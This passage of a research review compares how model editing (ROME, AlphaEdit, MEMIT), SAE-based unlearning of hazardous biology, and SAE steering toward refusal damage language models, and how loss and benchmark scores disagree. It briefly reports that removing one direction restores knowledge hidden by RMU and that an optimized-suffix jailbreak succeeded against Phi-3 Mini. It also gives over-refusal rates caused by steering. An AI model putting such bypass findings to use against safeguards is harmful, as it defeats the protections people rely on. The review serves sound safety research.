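Later papers have adopted the test anyway. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) uses the 50-sentence version alongside the edit scores to check for collapse.

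### Two different keys in one formula

The collapses first looked like a limitation of ROME itself. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that certain edits moved the weights about a thousand times as far as normal edits did. These edits broke the model even when they were made first, so damage accumulated from earlier edits couldn't be the cause.

Two groups then traced the problem to ROME's code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found that the code used two different keys where the formula has one. Write k̄ for the key averaged over random prefixes and k° for the key from the prompt without a prefix. The code computed

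ΔW = (v − Wk°)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk°)

If ROME uses the same key throughout, the denominator is k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄, which is positive for any nonzero key. If it uses two different keys, the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the update very large. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse. The numerator was about twice as large in the collapse cases, so their updates were roughly 500 times as large.

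The two keys are usually similar enough that the mistake is harmless. They differ most when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, as in nearly all the GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapses. Without a prefix, that token has nothing before it to attend to, and its key is very different from those of later tokens. At GPT-2 XL's edited layer, first-token keys lie an average of 0.58 from their common center, compared with 13.9 for other tokens. When Yang, Sun and colleagues added random text before the problem prompts, the keys became normal.

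Newer models such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B avoid these collapses because their tokenizers put a special token at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first. Removing that token made them collapse too.

Llama2-7b's 21 collapses follow a different pattern, in which the subject ends in a period, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr." Yang, Sun and colleagues did not explain this pattern. It may have the same origin as the model's massive activations, some of which occur at the first period. If the random prefix contains a period, the subject's period is no longer the first, and the two keys would differ sharply.

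The fix is to use k̄ everywhere. This cut the highest perplexity among GPT-2 XL's collapse cases from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the unedited model's 68.8. But the edits then usually failed on those prompts (5 percent efficacy), because they changed the output for k̄ while the prompts still produced the unusual key k°. Adding a random prefix when using the edited model raised efficacy to 100 percent, but generalization reached only 17 percent.

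The edit scores gave little warning of the error. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, and the original code scored 99.9 percent on efficacy, 96.3 on generalization and 75.8 on locality. When they applied the same edits one after another to a single model, one bad edit was enough to ruin everything after it:

| 5,000 edits in a row | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
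| Original code | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% |
| Corrected code | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% |

The corrected version still loses some task performance as edits accumulate, and its locality of 59.5 percent is not far above chance.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, reproduced the collapse in GPT-2 XL with edits that earlier studies had not used. One edit placed China in Antarctica, with "China" as a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. Perplexity rose about 50 times, and both the denominator and the size of the update were off by three orders of magnitude. Edits caused no such damage when the prompt started with "Sri Lanka", which takes more than one token, or had "Germany" in the middle. The corrected code returned all the measurements for the China edit to normal.

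Benz and colleagues also found that a successful edit may not work like a fact the model learned in training. They looked at which tokens ranked highest in the residual stream at each layer for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, a token related to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After an edit to "Germany", that answer already ranked first at layer 24. Efficacy doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on the final probabilities.

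### Good accuracy from a model that can't write

Perplexity can also indicate far more damage than a benchmark does. In *Navigating the Dual Facets*, Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024) applied up to 100 successive ROME edits to LLaMA-2-7B and repeated the experiment at different layers. They tested the edited models on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question and on which the unedited model scored 49.6 percent.

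Lin and colleagues measured perplexity differently from Yang, Sun and colleagues, who had used the edited model to score human-written sentences. Lin and colleagues generated answers to the CommonsenseQA questions with the edited model, then used a second model, Vicuna-7B, to score the first 20 tokens of each answer.

| Edited layer | 1 edit | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
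| 5 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| 25 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 18.4 | 9,830 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 603 | 78 | 1,444 |

After 100 edits to layer 20, accuracy was 46.3 percent, in line with the low perplexity. The models with edits to layers 25 and 30 also kept high accuracy, although they could no longer write a meaningful sentence. After 100 edits to layer 5, perplexity was only 14, but accuracy was 19 percent, about the same as guessing.

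An edited model can keep its accuracy because the test requires only one correct letter. Each prompt contains eight solved examples, and only the first token of the reply counts. The model predicts that token from an intact prompt, but from the second token on it also has to read its own output, so mistakes can build on one another.

The edits to layer 30 show how much accuracy depends on that first token. Accuracy was zero after 14 edits. After 20, the model consistently began its replies with one of the five letters again. By 50 edits, accuracy had recovered to about 45 percent, even though everything after the letter was still incoherent.

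Lin and colleagues suggest that the model kept its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Earlier research had found that shallow layers gather information from the examples at the answer labels, and that deeper layers use it to make the prediction. Using gradients, Lin and colleagues estimated how much edits changed this flow of information in a sentiment task. Edits to layer 15 disturbed it, while edits to layer 30 barely affected it, which makes sense in a 32-layer model because nearly all the attention between tokens has happened by then. The explanation is incomplete, however, because edits to layer 5 also changed the flow only slightly, yet accuracy fell to chance.

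Low perplexity on generated text can be just as misleading, because repetition is easy to predict. If a model keeps writing the same word and Vicuna gives each repetition a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or 1.1. That is far better than the 7.6 of a healthy model, and the text is worthless. Lin and colleagues therefore multiplied perplexity by a penalty:

adjusted perplexity = perplexity × e^(1 − ρ)

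where ρ is the share of short word sequences in the answer that are distinct. The penalty can never exceed e, or about 2.7, so the repeated word would still score only 3.0. The moderate values for layer 5 may therefore hide some repetition. This problem doesn't affect perplexity on human-written text, because the edited model then has no influence on the words.

The mismatch at layers 25 and 30 is at least as much a reason to doubt the benchmark as to doubt perplexity. A model that answers "B" and then produces gibberish is useless for most purposes, and perplexity was the better indicator of this problem.

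Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with GRACE, which leaves the weights unchanged and stores each edit separately, applying it when a new input is close enough to a stored one. With a strict threshold, 100 edits changed none of eight benchmark scores, but generalization was only 30 percent. Loosening the threshold raised generalization to 97 percent, but the score for writing working code fell to zero. MMLU fell only from 46.8 to 46.2 percent. Their version of MMLU only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

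### Methods that protect other knowledge

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reported that most editing methods could make only dozens of edits before general performance suffered. Newer methods are designed to make thousands, usually by restricting the directions in which an edit can change the weights.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to leave a sample of existing knowledge exactly as it was. It computes a matrix P that turns every key u in the sample into zero, and multiplies each update by it. The displacement for those keys is then

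ΔW P u = 0

however large ΔW is. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and in practice the method also ignores directions in which the keys vary by a negligible amount. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, locality still fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the original edit scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. It measured accuracy on six language tasks, including MMLU, and added BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), HellaSwag and XSTest. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

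Performance was mostly stable up to 3,000 edits, the limit of the original tests. Llama 3 8B's performance then fell sharply. By 10,000 edits, its MMLU score had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1 and its BoolQ score from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The XSTest score stayed fairly stable until about 5,000 edits, then fell as well. GPT-J kept more of its abilities, but it started much lower on several tasks.

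The edit scores also fell at around 5,000 edits, when efficacy was close to 50 percent in all four models tested. GPT-J's efficacy was back at 98 percent after 10,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real.

The edited models wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, where efficacy, generalization and locality matched the published values. An error in the text-generation code was partly responsible. Correcting it fixed the unedited models' text but not the edited models' text, so editing may have caused the remaining incoherence, although another software error is also possible.

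*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for gradual damage. A weight matrix is a sum of simple mappings, each of which takes one input direction to one output direction with its own strength. Keeping only the strongest mappings, which made up 5 percent of the total strength, preserved about 63 percent of Llama 3 8B's performance on a set of language tasks. Random changes to the strongest mappings did far more harm than equally large changes to the weak ones.

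They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. The strongest directions gradually rotated away from their original positions, and both edit scores and task performance collapsed after about round 10. Their remedy, REVIVE, removes any part of an update that reads from or writes to the strongest directions. With it, MEMIT still reached 83 percent efficacy on ZsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3.

The costs that papers report for such methods vary a lot:

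| Method | Number of edits | Costs reported |
|---|---|---|
| *MEMOIR* (2025) | 15,000 | Locality |
| REVIVE | up to 20,000 | Locality, fluency, consistency and GLUE language tasks |
| *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) | 10,000 | Five GLUE tasks, MMLU, GSM8K and two coding tests |
| *FisherEdit* (2026) | 1,000 | Six tasks, including coding and science, and perplexity |

The four studies use different tests and different numbers of edits, so their performance losses can't be compared directly. *FisherEdit* comes closest to the practice in SAE research, because it tracks perplexity on Wikipedia text as edits accumulate. Perplexity rose from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000, which is equivalent to a 0.026-nat increase in loss. This increase doesn't include the effect of the first 200 edits.

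Locality alone is an especially poor guide for these methods, because an editor that changes nothing gets a perfect score. In *MEMOIR*'s comparison at 15,000 edits, an older method, WISE, had a locality of 1.00 but a reliability of only 0.43, meaning that 43 percent of its edits succeeded. MEMOIR scored 0.98 on locality and 0.87 on reliability. Locality does detect some collapses, since AlphaEdit scored zero on it in the same test.

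### Unchanged accuracy and worse judgment

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested for a kind of damage that neither edit scores nor MMLU would detect. Many deployed models answer questions using retrieved documents, and have to decide whether to trust a document that contradicts what they learned in training. Anand measured how 1,000 edits affected this decision for 174 unedited facts.

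For each fact, Anand compared the probability of the model's memorized answer with that of the answer in a supplied passage, which could be correct, outdated or deliberately misleading. Anand used the size of the gap between the two probabilities as the model's confidence. A reliable model makes few errors when it answers only the questions with the highest confidence, so Anand averaged the error rate over every possible confidence cutoff. The last column gives the rise in that average.

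| 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | MMLU | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.8 | 62.75% | 0 |
| Gentle LoRA | 29.0 | 62.75% | 0.107 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 39.2 | 61.00% | 0.124 |
| MEMIT | 11.5 | 60.50% | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 30.7 | 27.50% | 0.164 |
| Weak random noise, no edits | 9.9 | 62.50% | 0.005 |
| Strong random noise, no edits | 26.0 | 37.25% | 0.088 |

LoRA trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. The gentle version, which used more cautious settings, left MMLU unchanged but tripled perplexity and made the model much worse at judging documents. Strong random noise gave a similar perplexity but lowered MMLU by 25 points. AlphaEdit also gave a similar perplexity, but its MMLU score was near the 25 percent expected from guessing. At this level of perplexity, MMLU accuracy can therefore be anywhere from unchanged to near chance.

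Gentle LoRA's perplexity had already reached 22 after 100 edits, while its MMLU score was unchanged. One likely reason is that training on short factual statements changes the probabilities the model assigns to ordinary text without reducing its ability to pick an answer. The MMLU scores move in steps of 0.25 points, which suggests that Anand's test had 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 points. It could therefore have missed a small loss.

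Editing also harmed the models' judgment when they wrote free answers using retrieved documents. To make the test difficult, each question came with one correct, one outdated and one misleading document. Accuracy fell from 59.2 percent in the original model to 47.1 percent with gentle LoRA and 45.4 percent with MEMIT. The effect went in the same direction in a second model, Mistral 7B, but its size varied threefold depending on the order of the same 1,000 edits.

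The order mattered even more for AlphaEdit, whose three runs on Qwen ended with MMLU at 27.5, 24.5 and 51.75 percent and perplexity at 31, 1,766 and 15. Suresh and Hariharan counted a smaller model in the same family, Qwen2.5-3B, among AlphaEdit's successes after 2,000 edits, based on edit scores. They did not test that model on MMLU, and the edit scores might not have revealed a collapse. Three of Anand's five combinations of model and editing method fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, with efficacy at 100 percent and nothing unusual in locality.

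## Removing biology knowledge from Gemma: next-token loss and test accuracy disagree

Unlearning means removing some piece of knowledge from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) compares two ways of making Google's Gemma-2-2b-it fail questions on hazardous biology. One sets selected sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to negative values while the model runs. The other, RMU, retrains some of the weights. At similar levels of forgetting, the SAE method raised next-token loss less, but RMU did less harm to accuracy on unrelated exam subjects, so which method looks better depends on which cost a paper reports.

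### Clamping features and retraining weights

Both methods use a forget set, here texts on the dangerous topic, and a retain set, here Wikipedia articles. Farrell and colleagues took a public SAE with 16,000 features at layer 3 and chose features in three steps:

1. Count how often each feature is active on each set.
2. Discard features that are active on more than a chosen share of the retain set's tokens, such as 1 percent.
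3. Keep the 10, 20 or 50 remaining features that are active most often on the forget set.

Whenever a chosen feature is active on a token, with strength z, they clamp it, which means setting its strength to a fixed value −c. If d is the feature's direction, the activation moves by

δ = −(c + z) d

and it doesn't move where the feature is inactive. The rest of the activation presumably stays as it was. Splicing in the SAE's full reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.89 nats, whereas some of the increases from clamping were so close to zero that the researchers added 0.005 nats to every plotted value for clarity.

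Setting a feature to zero has almost no effect. Farrell and colleagues clamped one feature in an older model, gemma-2b-it, that fires on text about evolution and natural selection. Values down to −5 barely changed the model's answer to a test question. By about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with more than 99 percent probability, yet loss had hardly risen. Stronger clamping didn't change that answer. It increased the added loss by several orders of magnitude, but the added loss remained small.

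RMU stands for representation misdirection for unlearning. It trains weights in three layers to minimize

‖h(forget) − s u‖² + α ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

where h is the activation in the model being trained, h₀ is the original model's activation on the same text, and u is a random direction. The first term pushes activations on dangerous text toward a long random vector that later layers can't use. The second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Farrell and colleagues tried three values each for s, α and the layer.

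Clamping and RMU may work more similarly than they appear to. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai (2024) found that removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations restores much of the lost knowledge. They suggested that RMU partly works by detecting dangerous prompts and adding a vector large enough to overwhelm the rest of the activations. To test whether clamping also works this way, Farrell and colleagues kept the trigger but pushed the activations along a random feature's direction. In Gemma-2-2b-it, the model forgot substantially less and loss rose more, so the direction matters there. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked just as well.

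### Questions the model reliably answers

The hazardous questions come from the 1,273 four-option biology questions in the WMDP benchmark. gemma-2b-it answers 44 percent correctly, but guessing would give 25 percent, so many of its correct answers may be luck. Farrell and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the original model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options. A model that always picks the same letter is right under only six of those orderings.

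This left 172 questions for gemma-2b-it. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with Gemma-2-2b-it in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* and counted 522. Passing the filter doesn't guarantee that the model knows the biology. For 39 of the 172 questions, gemma-2b-it picked the right option in every ordering when shown only the answer options. This may be partly because the longest option is correct in 42 percent of the full set.

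Farrell and colleagues measured the cost both as the rise in next-token loss on 50,000 tokens of general web text and as accuracy on four MMLU subjects: US history, geography, computer science and human aging. They applied the same filter to the questions in these subjects, which left 97 for gemma-2b-it and 300 for Gemma-2-2b-it.

The filter also affects the measured drop in accuracy. The original model scores 100 percent by construction, so an intervention cannot raise the score. The filter keeps the questions the model answers most reliably, so an intervention could damage less reliable knowledge without lowering the score.

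### Opposite rankings

On Gemma-2-2b-it, clamping generally added less loss than RMU for the same amount of forgetting, but the clamped model got more MMLU questions wrong. Clamping 10 features also added less loss than clamping 20 or 50, but MMLU accuracy did not clearly differ among the three. Farrell and colleagues gave more weight to the MMLU results and concluded that clamping has side effects similar to or larger than RMU's.

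The original comparison appears only as a plot. The closest printed figures come from Muhamed and colleagues, who tuned each method to forget as much as possible while the model kept at least 99 percent of its accuracy on similar MMLU questions. Clamping lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 59.2 percent, and RMU lowered it to 50.0 percent. This supports the MMLU half of the reversal. Their table doesn't include loss on web text, so the evidence for the other half is the original plot, which covers one small model and one SAE.

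An SAE method can do much worse than this on benchmarks. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge from the same model. Their SAE method subtracts a large multiple of one feature's direction, even when the feature is inactive. They also tested gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly.

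| Method | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 39.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 29.1% | 50.9% | 0.8% |
| One SAE feature, strength −500 | 27.1% | 25.1% | 0.0% |

RMU and the SAE method have the same forgetting score, but the steered model is also at chance on MMLU. It can no longer answer questions of any kind, so we can't tell from its low cybersecurity score whether the method found the right knowledge. The measured damage can also depend on the benchmark. Gradient ascent lowered the MMLU score by six points but removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve school mathematics problems.

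### What an average over web text hides

As with the GPT-4 splice, the same average rise in loss can come from heavy damage to a few tokens or slight damage to all of them. If the loss rises by 3 nats on one token in a hundred, the average rises by only 0.03 nats, but the probability of the correct token falls about twentyfold on the affected tokens, for example from 90 to 4.5 percent. If the loss instead rises by 0.03 nats on every token, a probability of 90 percent falls only to about 87 percent, and few answers would change.

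Clamping probably resembles the first case, because the model runs as before on most ordinary text. If each of 10 features is active on at most 1 percent of retain tokens, clamping directly changes at most 10 percent of those tokens.

An exam answer is more exposed, because the model chooses one letter after reading the whole prompt. Suppose the chosen features fire by mistake on 1 percent of tokens, independently of one another. In a question of 100 tokens, the chance of at least one mistake is

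1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

and a single strong push may be enough to change the answer. Real mistakes cluster in certain texts, so 63 percent is too high, but the problem grows with the length of the question. A disturbed token can affect later tokens in web text too, but the model can often predict those from nearby words. Farrell and colleagues report only the average loss, so they didn't test this explanation.

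### Side effects that neither cost detects

After RMU training, gemma-2b-it chose option A on 62 percent of questions, up from 25 percent. This model's loss rose little and its accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions did not change, so neither measurement revealed the shift toward A.

The forgetting score can also hide a bias toward one letter. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always chooses A scores 25 percent, the same as one that has lost the knowledge and guesses at random. Counting how often the model picks each letter would distinguish the two without extra runs.

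RMU can also make a model fail harmless questions that mention the forgotten topic. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with a phrase from that topic, and the RMU model's accuracy fell to near chance. Ordinary MMLU questions rarely contain such phrases, so the standard score doesn't reveal the problem. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) calls the ability to handle such questions retain-robustness. *BLUR* (2025) reports that several other unlearning methods are relatively robust to similar insertions, though it tested them on different forgotten material.

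More recently, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested RMU on Llama-3.2-3B, with the Challenger space shuttle disaster as the topic to forget. The model's general-knowledge score fell only from 86 to 84 percent, but its accuracy on harmless questions that share words with the topic, such as one about the ocean trench Challenger Deep, fell from 70 to 56 percent. When asked which letter is the first to repeat in the word "Challenger", the model wrote "Answer" over and over. It also lost every fact it had known about the shuttle that didn't concern the disaster.

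Yet knowledge of the disaster remained in the model. The model showed knowledge of only 4 percent of the target facts when asked directly, but of all of them when given the fact and asked for the event. Most other methods improved when Peleg and colleagues used training data that marks more precisely what to keep, but RMU hardly improved.

### Clamping only when the text is about the topic

Muhamed and colleagues attributed the side effects of clamping to its trigger, which looks at one token at a time. Their conditional version first computes

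ρ = share of the text's tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active

and intervenes only if ρ is higher than in 95 percent of the retain texts. One stray activation in a long history question then has no effect. When the text does pass the threshold, the method clamps all the chosen features on every token, including those where they were inactive.

The table gives each method's most effective setting under the 99 percent rule. In MT-Bench, another language model grades free-form answers on a ten-point scale. SCRUB trains the model to move its predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and toward them on the retain set.

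| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU subset | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| SCRUB | 95.0% | 99.4% | 6.09 |
| Clamping whenever a feature is active | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Conditional clamping | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

Conditional clamping lowers the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions to near chance, with about the same drop in MMLU accuracy as the other methods. But the MMLU subjects are an easy test, because history and geography questions rarely activate biology features. All of the method's errors were in human aging, the subject closest to biology. These were only about two questions, but they suggest that harmless biology questions would be a harder test.

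Karvonen and colleagues use nearly the same rule to score SAEs on unlearning. They try 16 combinations of feature threshold, number of features and clamping strength, discard any that don't keep MMLU accuracy above 99 percent, and report the lowest accuracy on the hazardous questions among the rest. Setting the minimum MMLU accuracy in advance makes methods easier to compare, since each gets a single score.

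With about 300 questions, 1 percent is three wrong answers, so a single question can decide whether a setting satisfies the rule. Taking the best of 16 settings also favors those that scored well by chance. The rule also detects only damage that the chosen questions measure. SCRUB passes it easily, although its free-form answers became clearly worse.

A rule that lets extra forgetting make up for lost accuracy can give a different winner. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, raised the threshold at which a biology feature triggers clamping. In one version, the trigger leads to clamping a single feature associated with refusal. They combined both results in one score:

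score = R(MMLU) × (1 − R(hazardous))

R is the share of the original model's above-chance accuracy that remains, capped at one.

| Gemma-2-2b | Hazardous biology | MMLU subset | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamping the biology features | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Clamping the refusal feature | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

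The refusal clamp has the best combined score, but it would fail a 99 percent rule that RMU passes. The comparison also somewhat favors clamping, because its features were chosen by contrasting dangerous biology with harmless biology, while RMU's retain set contained only Wikipedia articles. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may inflate their scores on subjects related to biology.

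Small models limit all of this work, because researchers can only measure the removal of knowledge that a model has. Karvonen and colleagues could use only one of the existing unlearning test sets, because Gemma-2-2B did too poorly on the others.

### Predicting which subjects suffer

General text contains information about which subjects an intervention has damaged, but averaging the loss discards it. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, recovered some of it by comparing a model's features before and after RMU. They ran both versions on about 200 million tokens of general text and trained a crosscoder, an SAE with one shared set of features and a separate decoder for each version. If a feature's vector is much shorter in the decoder for the post-RMU version, unlearning has probably weakened that feature. A language model then described the weakened features and assigned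 each a subject label.

Kassem and colleagues compared these labels with the MMLU categories in which accuracy had fallen. The predictions were 96 percent accurate for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 98 percent for Zephyr-7B and 92 percent for Llama 3 8B, compared with 47 percent for random choices. GPT-4o, when asked which subjects sounded related to the forgotten topic, did much worse than the crosscoder. Some of the accuracy drops used to score the predictions may be noise, because many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions.

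Training a crosscoder with around 100,000 features takes far more compute than running MMLU on both versions of the model. The method is therefore most useful for finding damage in areas that no benchmark covers, but its accuracy is harder to check there.

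## Steering toward refusal or a style: losses on unrelated test questions

Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, solves 82.5 percent of GSM8K's school mathematics problems. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, raised one SAE feature in this model to make it refuse dangerous requests more often. Its GSM8K score fell to 70.0 percent at a moderate setting and 35.6 percent at a strong one. The model got more problems wrong, but the researchers found none that it had refused.

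Researchers who steer a model toward refusal or a style mostly report benchmark accuracy, refusals of harmless requests, and how well the answers read. They rarely report next-token loss. Results on the three common measures can conflict as much as loss and accuracy did in the unlearning experiments.

### Holding one feature at a fixed value

O'Brien and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features, 32 active per token, on the residual stream after Phi-3 Mini's sixth layer. To find a refusal feature, they asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then set each feature's activation to 12, one feature at a time, and tested the model on 250 Wild Guard prompts, which include safe and unsafe requests, some disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions. Feature 22373 produced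 the most refusals of unsafe requests, so they used it in their main experiments.

In the unlearning experiments, clamping changed only the tokens on which a chosen feature was already active. Here the feature has the value c on every token, whatever the text is about. O'Brien and colleagues also add the SAE's reconstruction error back. If the feature's direction is d and its natural strength is z, the next layer receives

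x̂ + (c − z)d + (x − x̂) = x + (c − z)d

The reconstruction x̂ cancels. On most tokens z is zero, so the intervention adds the same vector, cd, each time, as in ordinary vector steering. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, derive the same result for a method that adds fixed amounts to many features. When they replaced the SAE with one precomputed vector in four models, the activations differed on average by less than two parts in ten million. With the error added back, the SAE only supplies directions, so its FVU doesn't directly affect the performance loss from steering.

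| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | Setting 10 | Setting 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe Wild Guard requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe XSTest requests refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the setting from 10 to 12 increases refusals of unsafe requests by only 5 points, but it increases refusals of safe requests by 28 points and lowers the GSM8K score by 34 points. Much weaker settings can be enough against some attacks. One type of attack, which appends an optimized string of characters to a dangerous request, succeeded 54 percent of the time on the unsteered model and 13 percent of the time with feature 22373 and a second refusal feature both set to 4. With those settings, the model scored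 65.8 percent on MMLU and 84.5 percent on GSM8K.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as XSTest's "How can I kill a Python process?" It is the most obvious side effect of steering toward refusal, and benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to it. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that told the model to be responsible. Accuracy stayed at 68.0 percent on MMLU and 83.5 percent on GSM8K, but the model refused 55.2 percent of the safe XSTest requests, more than at either steering setting.

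Two steering features can also give similar MMLU scores but different refusal rates. Steering with the second refusal feature, 20528, at 12 gave an MMLU score of 57.5 percent, close to the 58.6 percent from feature 22373 at 10. But the model refused only 19 percent of safe Wild Guard requests with feature 20528, compared with 41 percent with feature 22373. It also refused fewer unsafe requests (79 percent compared with 91 percent), so neither feature is better on both measures.

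### Why accuracy fell

The steered model chose option C on MMLU far more often than any other letter, although the correct answers are spread almost evenly. A habit like this can lower the score without any loss of knowledge. If the model picked C regardless on three questions in four and answered the rest as before, its accuracy would be

0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 68.8 ≈ 36 percent

which is the score at setting 12. The real bias may have been weaker, with other errors making up the difference. A preference for one letter can't explain the loss on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number.

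Every MMLU subject got worse, including those with no questions that might prompt a refusal. High school world history fell the most, from 81 to 27 percent, and college mathematics the least, from 35 to 30. Mathematics started only 10 points above chance, so its small drop isn't evidence that the model kept its mathematical ability. Several subjects with unusually long questions (the three high school history subjects, professional medicine and professional law) ended between 25 and 27 percent. Perhaps steering by a constant amount does more harm when it is applied to more tokens, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test this.

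To test whether the losses were specific to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues amplified another feature, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy. Benchmark accuracy fell by similar or larger amounts. One answer credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They conclude that the losses come from feature steering in general, rather than from a conflict between safety and capability. The experiment doesn't show whether the losses depend on what the features mean or only on how large the added vectors are. Adding random vectors of the same length would help to answer this.

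In another experiment, they multiplied feature 22373's natural value instead of setting it to a fixed value, which should leave text without the feature unaffected. Multiplying by 100 barely changed MMLU and GSM8K scores, but refusals of safe XSTest requests rose from 22 to 33 percent. Multiplying by 500 lowered MMLU to 1.8 percent, far below chance, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers. The feature must therefore be weakly active in ordinary exam questions.

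Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. With one refusal feature set to 2.5, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 60 to 80 percent, while MMLU fell from 68 to 59 percent and GSM8K from 79 to 61 percent. At 3.0, MMLU was at 53 percent and GSM8K at 7 percent. A paper that tested only MMLU would have reported a 15-point loss and missed the much larger loss in school mathematics. *AbsTopK* (2025) also reports that conventional SAE steering improved safety scores in Qwen and Gemma models but lowered MMLU.

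### Separating the splice from the steering

O'Brien and colleagues also ran the benchmarks with the SAE's reconstruction in place and no steering.

| Phi-3 Mini | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| SAE reconstruction, no steering | 66.46% | 66.25% | 85.67% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 58.62% | 60.11% | 69.98% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 35.98% | 53.82% | 35.56% |

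At face value, splicing lowers the MMLU score by 2.3 points and improves the other two scores. Steering then lowers the MMLU score by a further 7.8 points at setting 10, or 30.5 points at setting 12.

The error term complicates this split. If the researchers add the error back and leave the feature alone, the next layer receives exactly x, and no answer can change. The second row can therefore measure the loss from splicing only if they left the error out for that run. In that case, it measures a loss that the steered models did not have, because they kept the error.

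The baseline is doubtful too. The original model's three scores are identical to those Microsoft published in the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), so O'Brien and colleagues may have copied them instead of running the tests themselves. Their results by subject support this possibility. Weighted by the number of questions, the steered model's scores average 35.98 percent, which matches the table, but the original model's scores average 67.3 percent, not the 68.8 percent in the table. Small differences in prompts and grading could easily explain a gap of that size, as well as the apparent improvement on GSM8K.

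A later experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives another estimate of the baseline. They steered only when a classifier judged a prompt unsafe, and otherwise bypassed the SAE. Nearly all benchmark questions should count as safe, so the scores should be close to the original model's under the same test conditions. The scores were 66.2 percent on MMLU, 65.7 on TruthfulQA and 84.7 on GSM8K, all within a point of the spliced model's. The splice probably lowered the MMLU score by at most about one point, and nearly all the loss came from steering.

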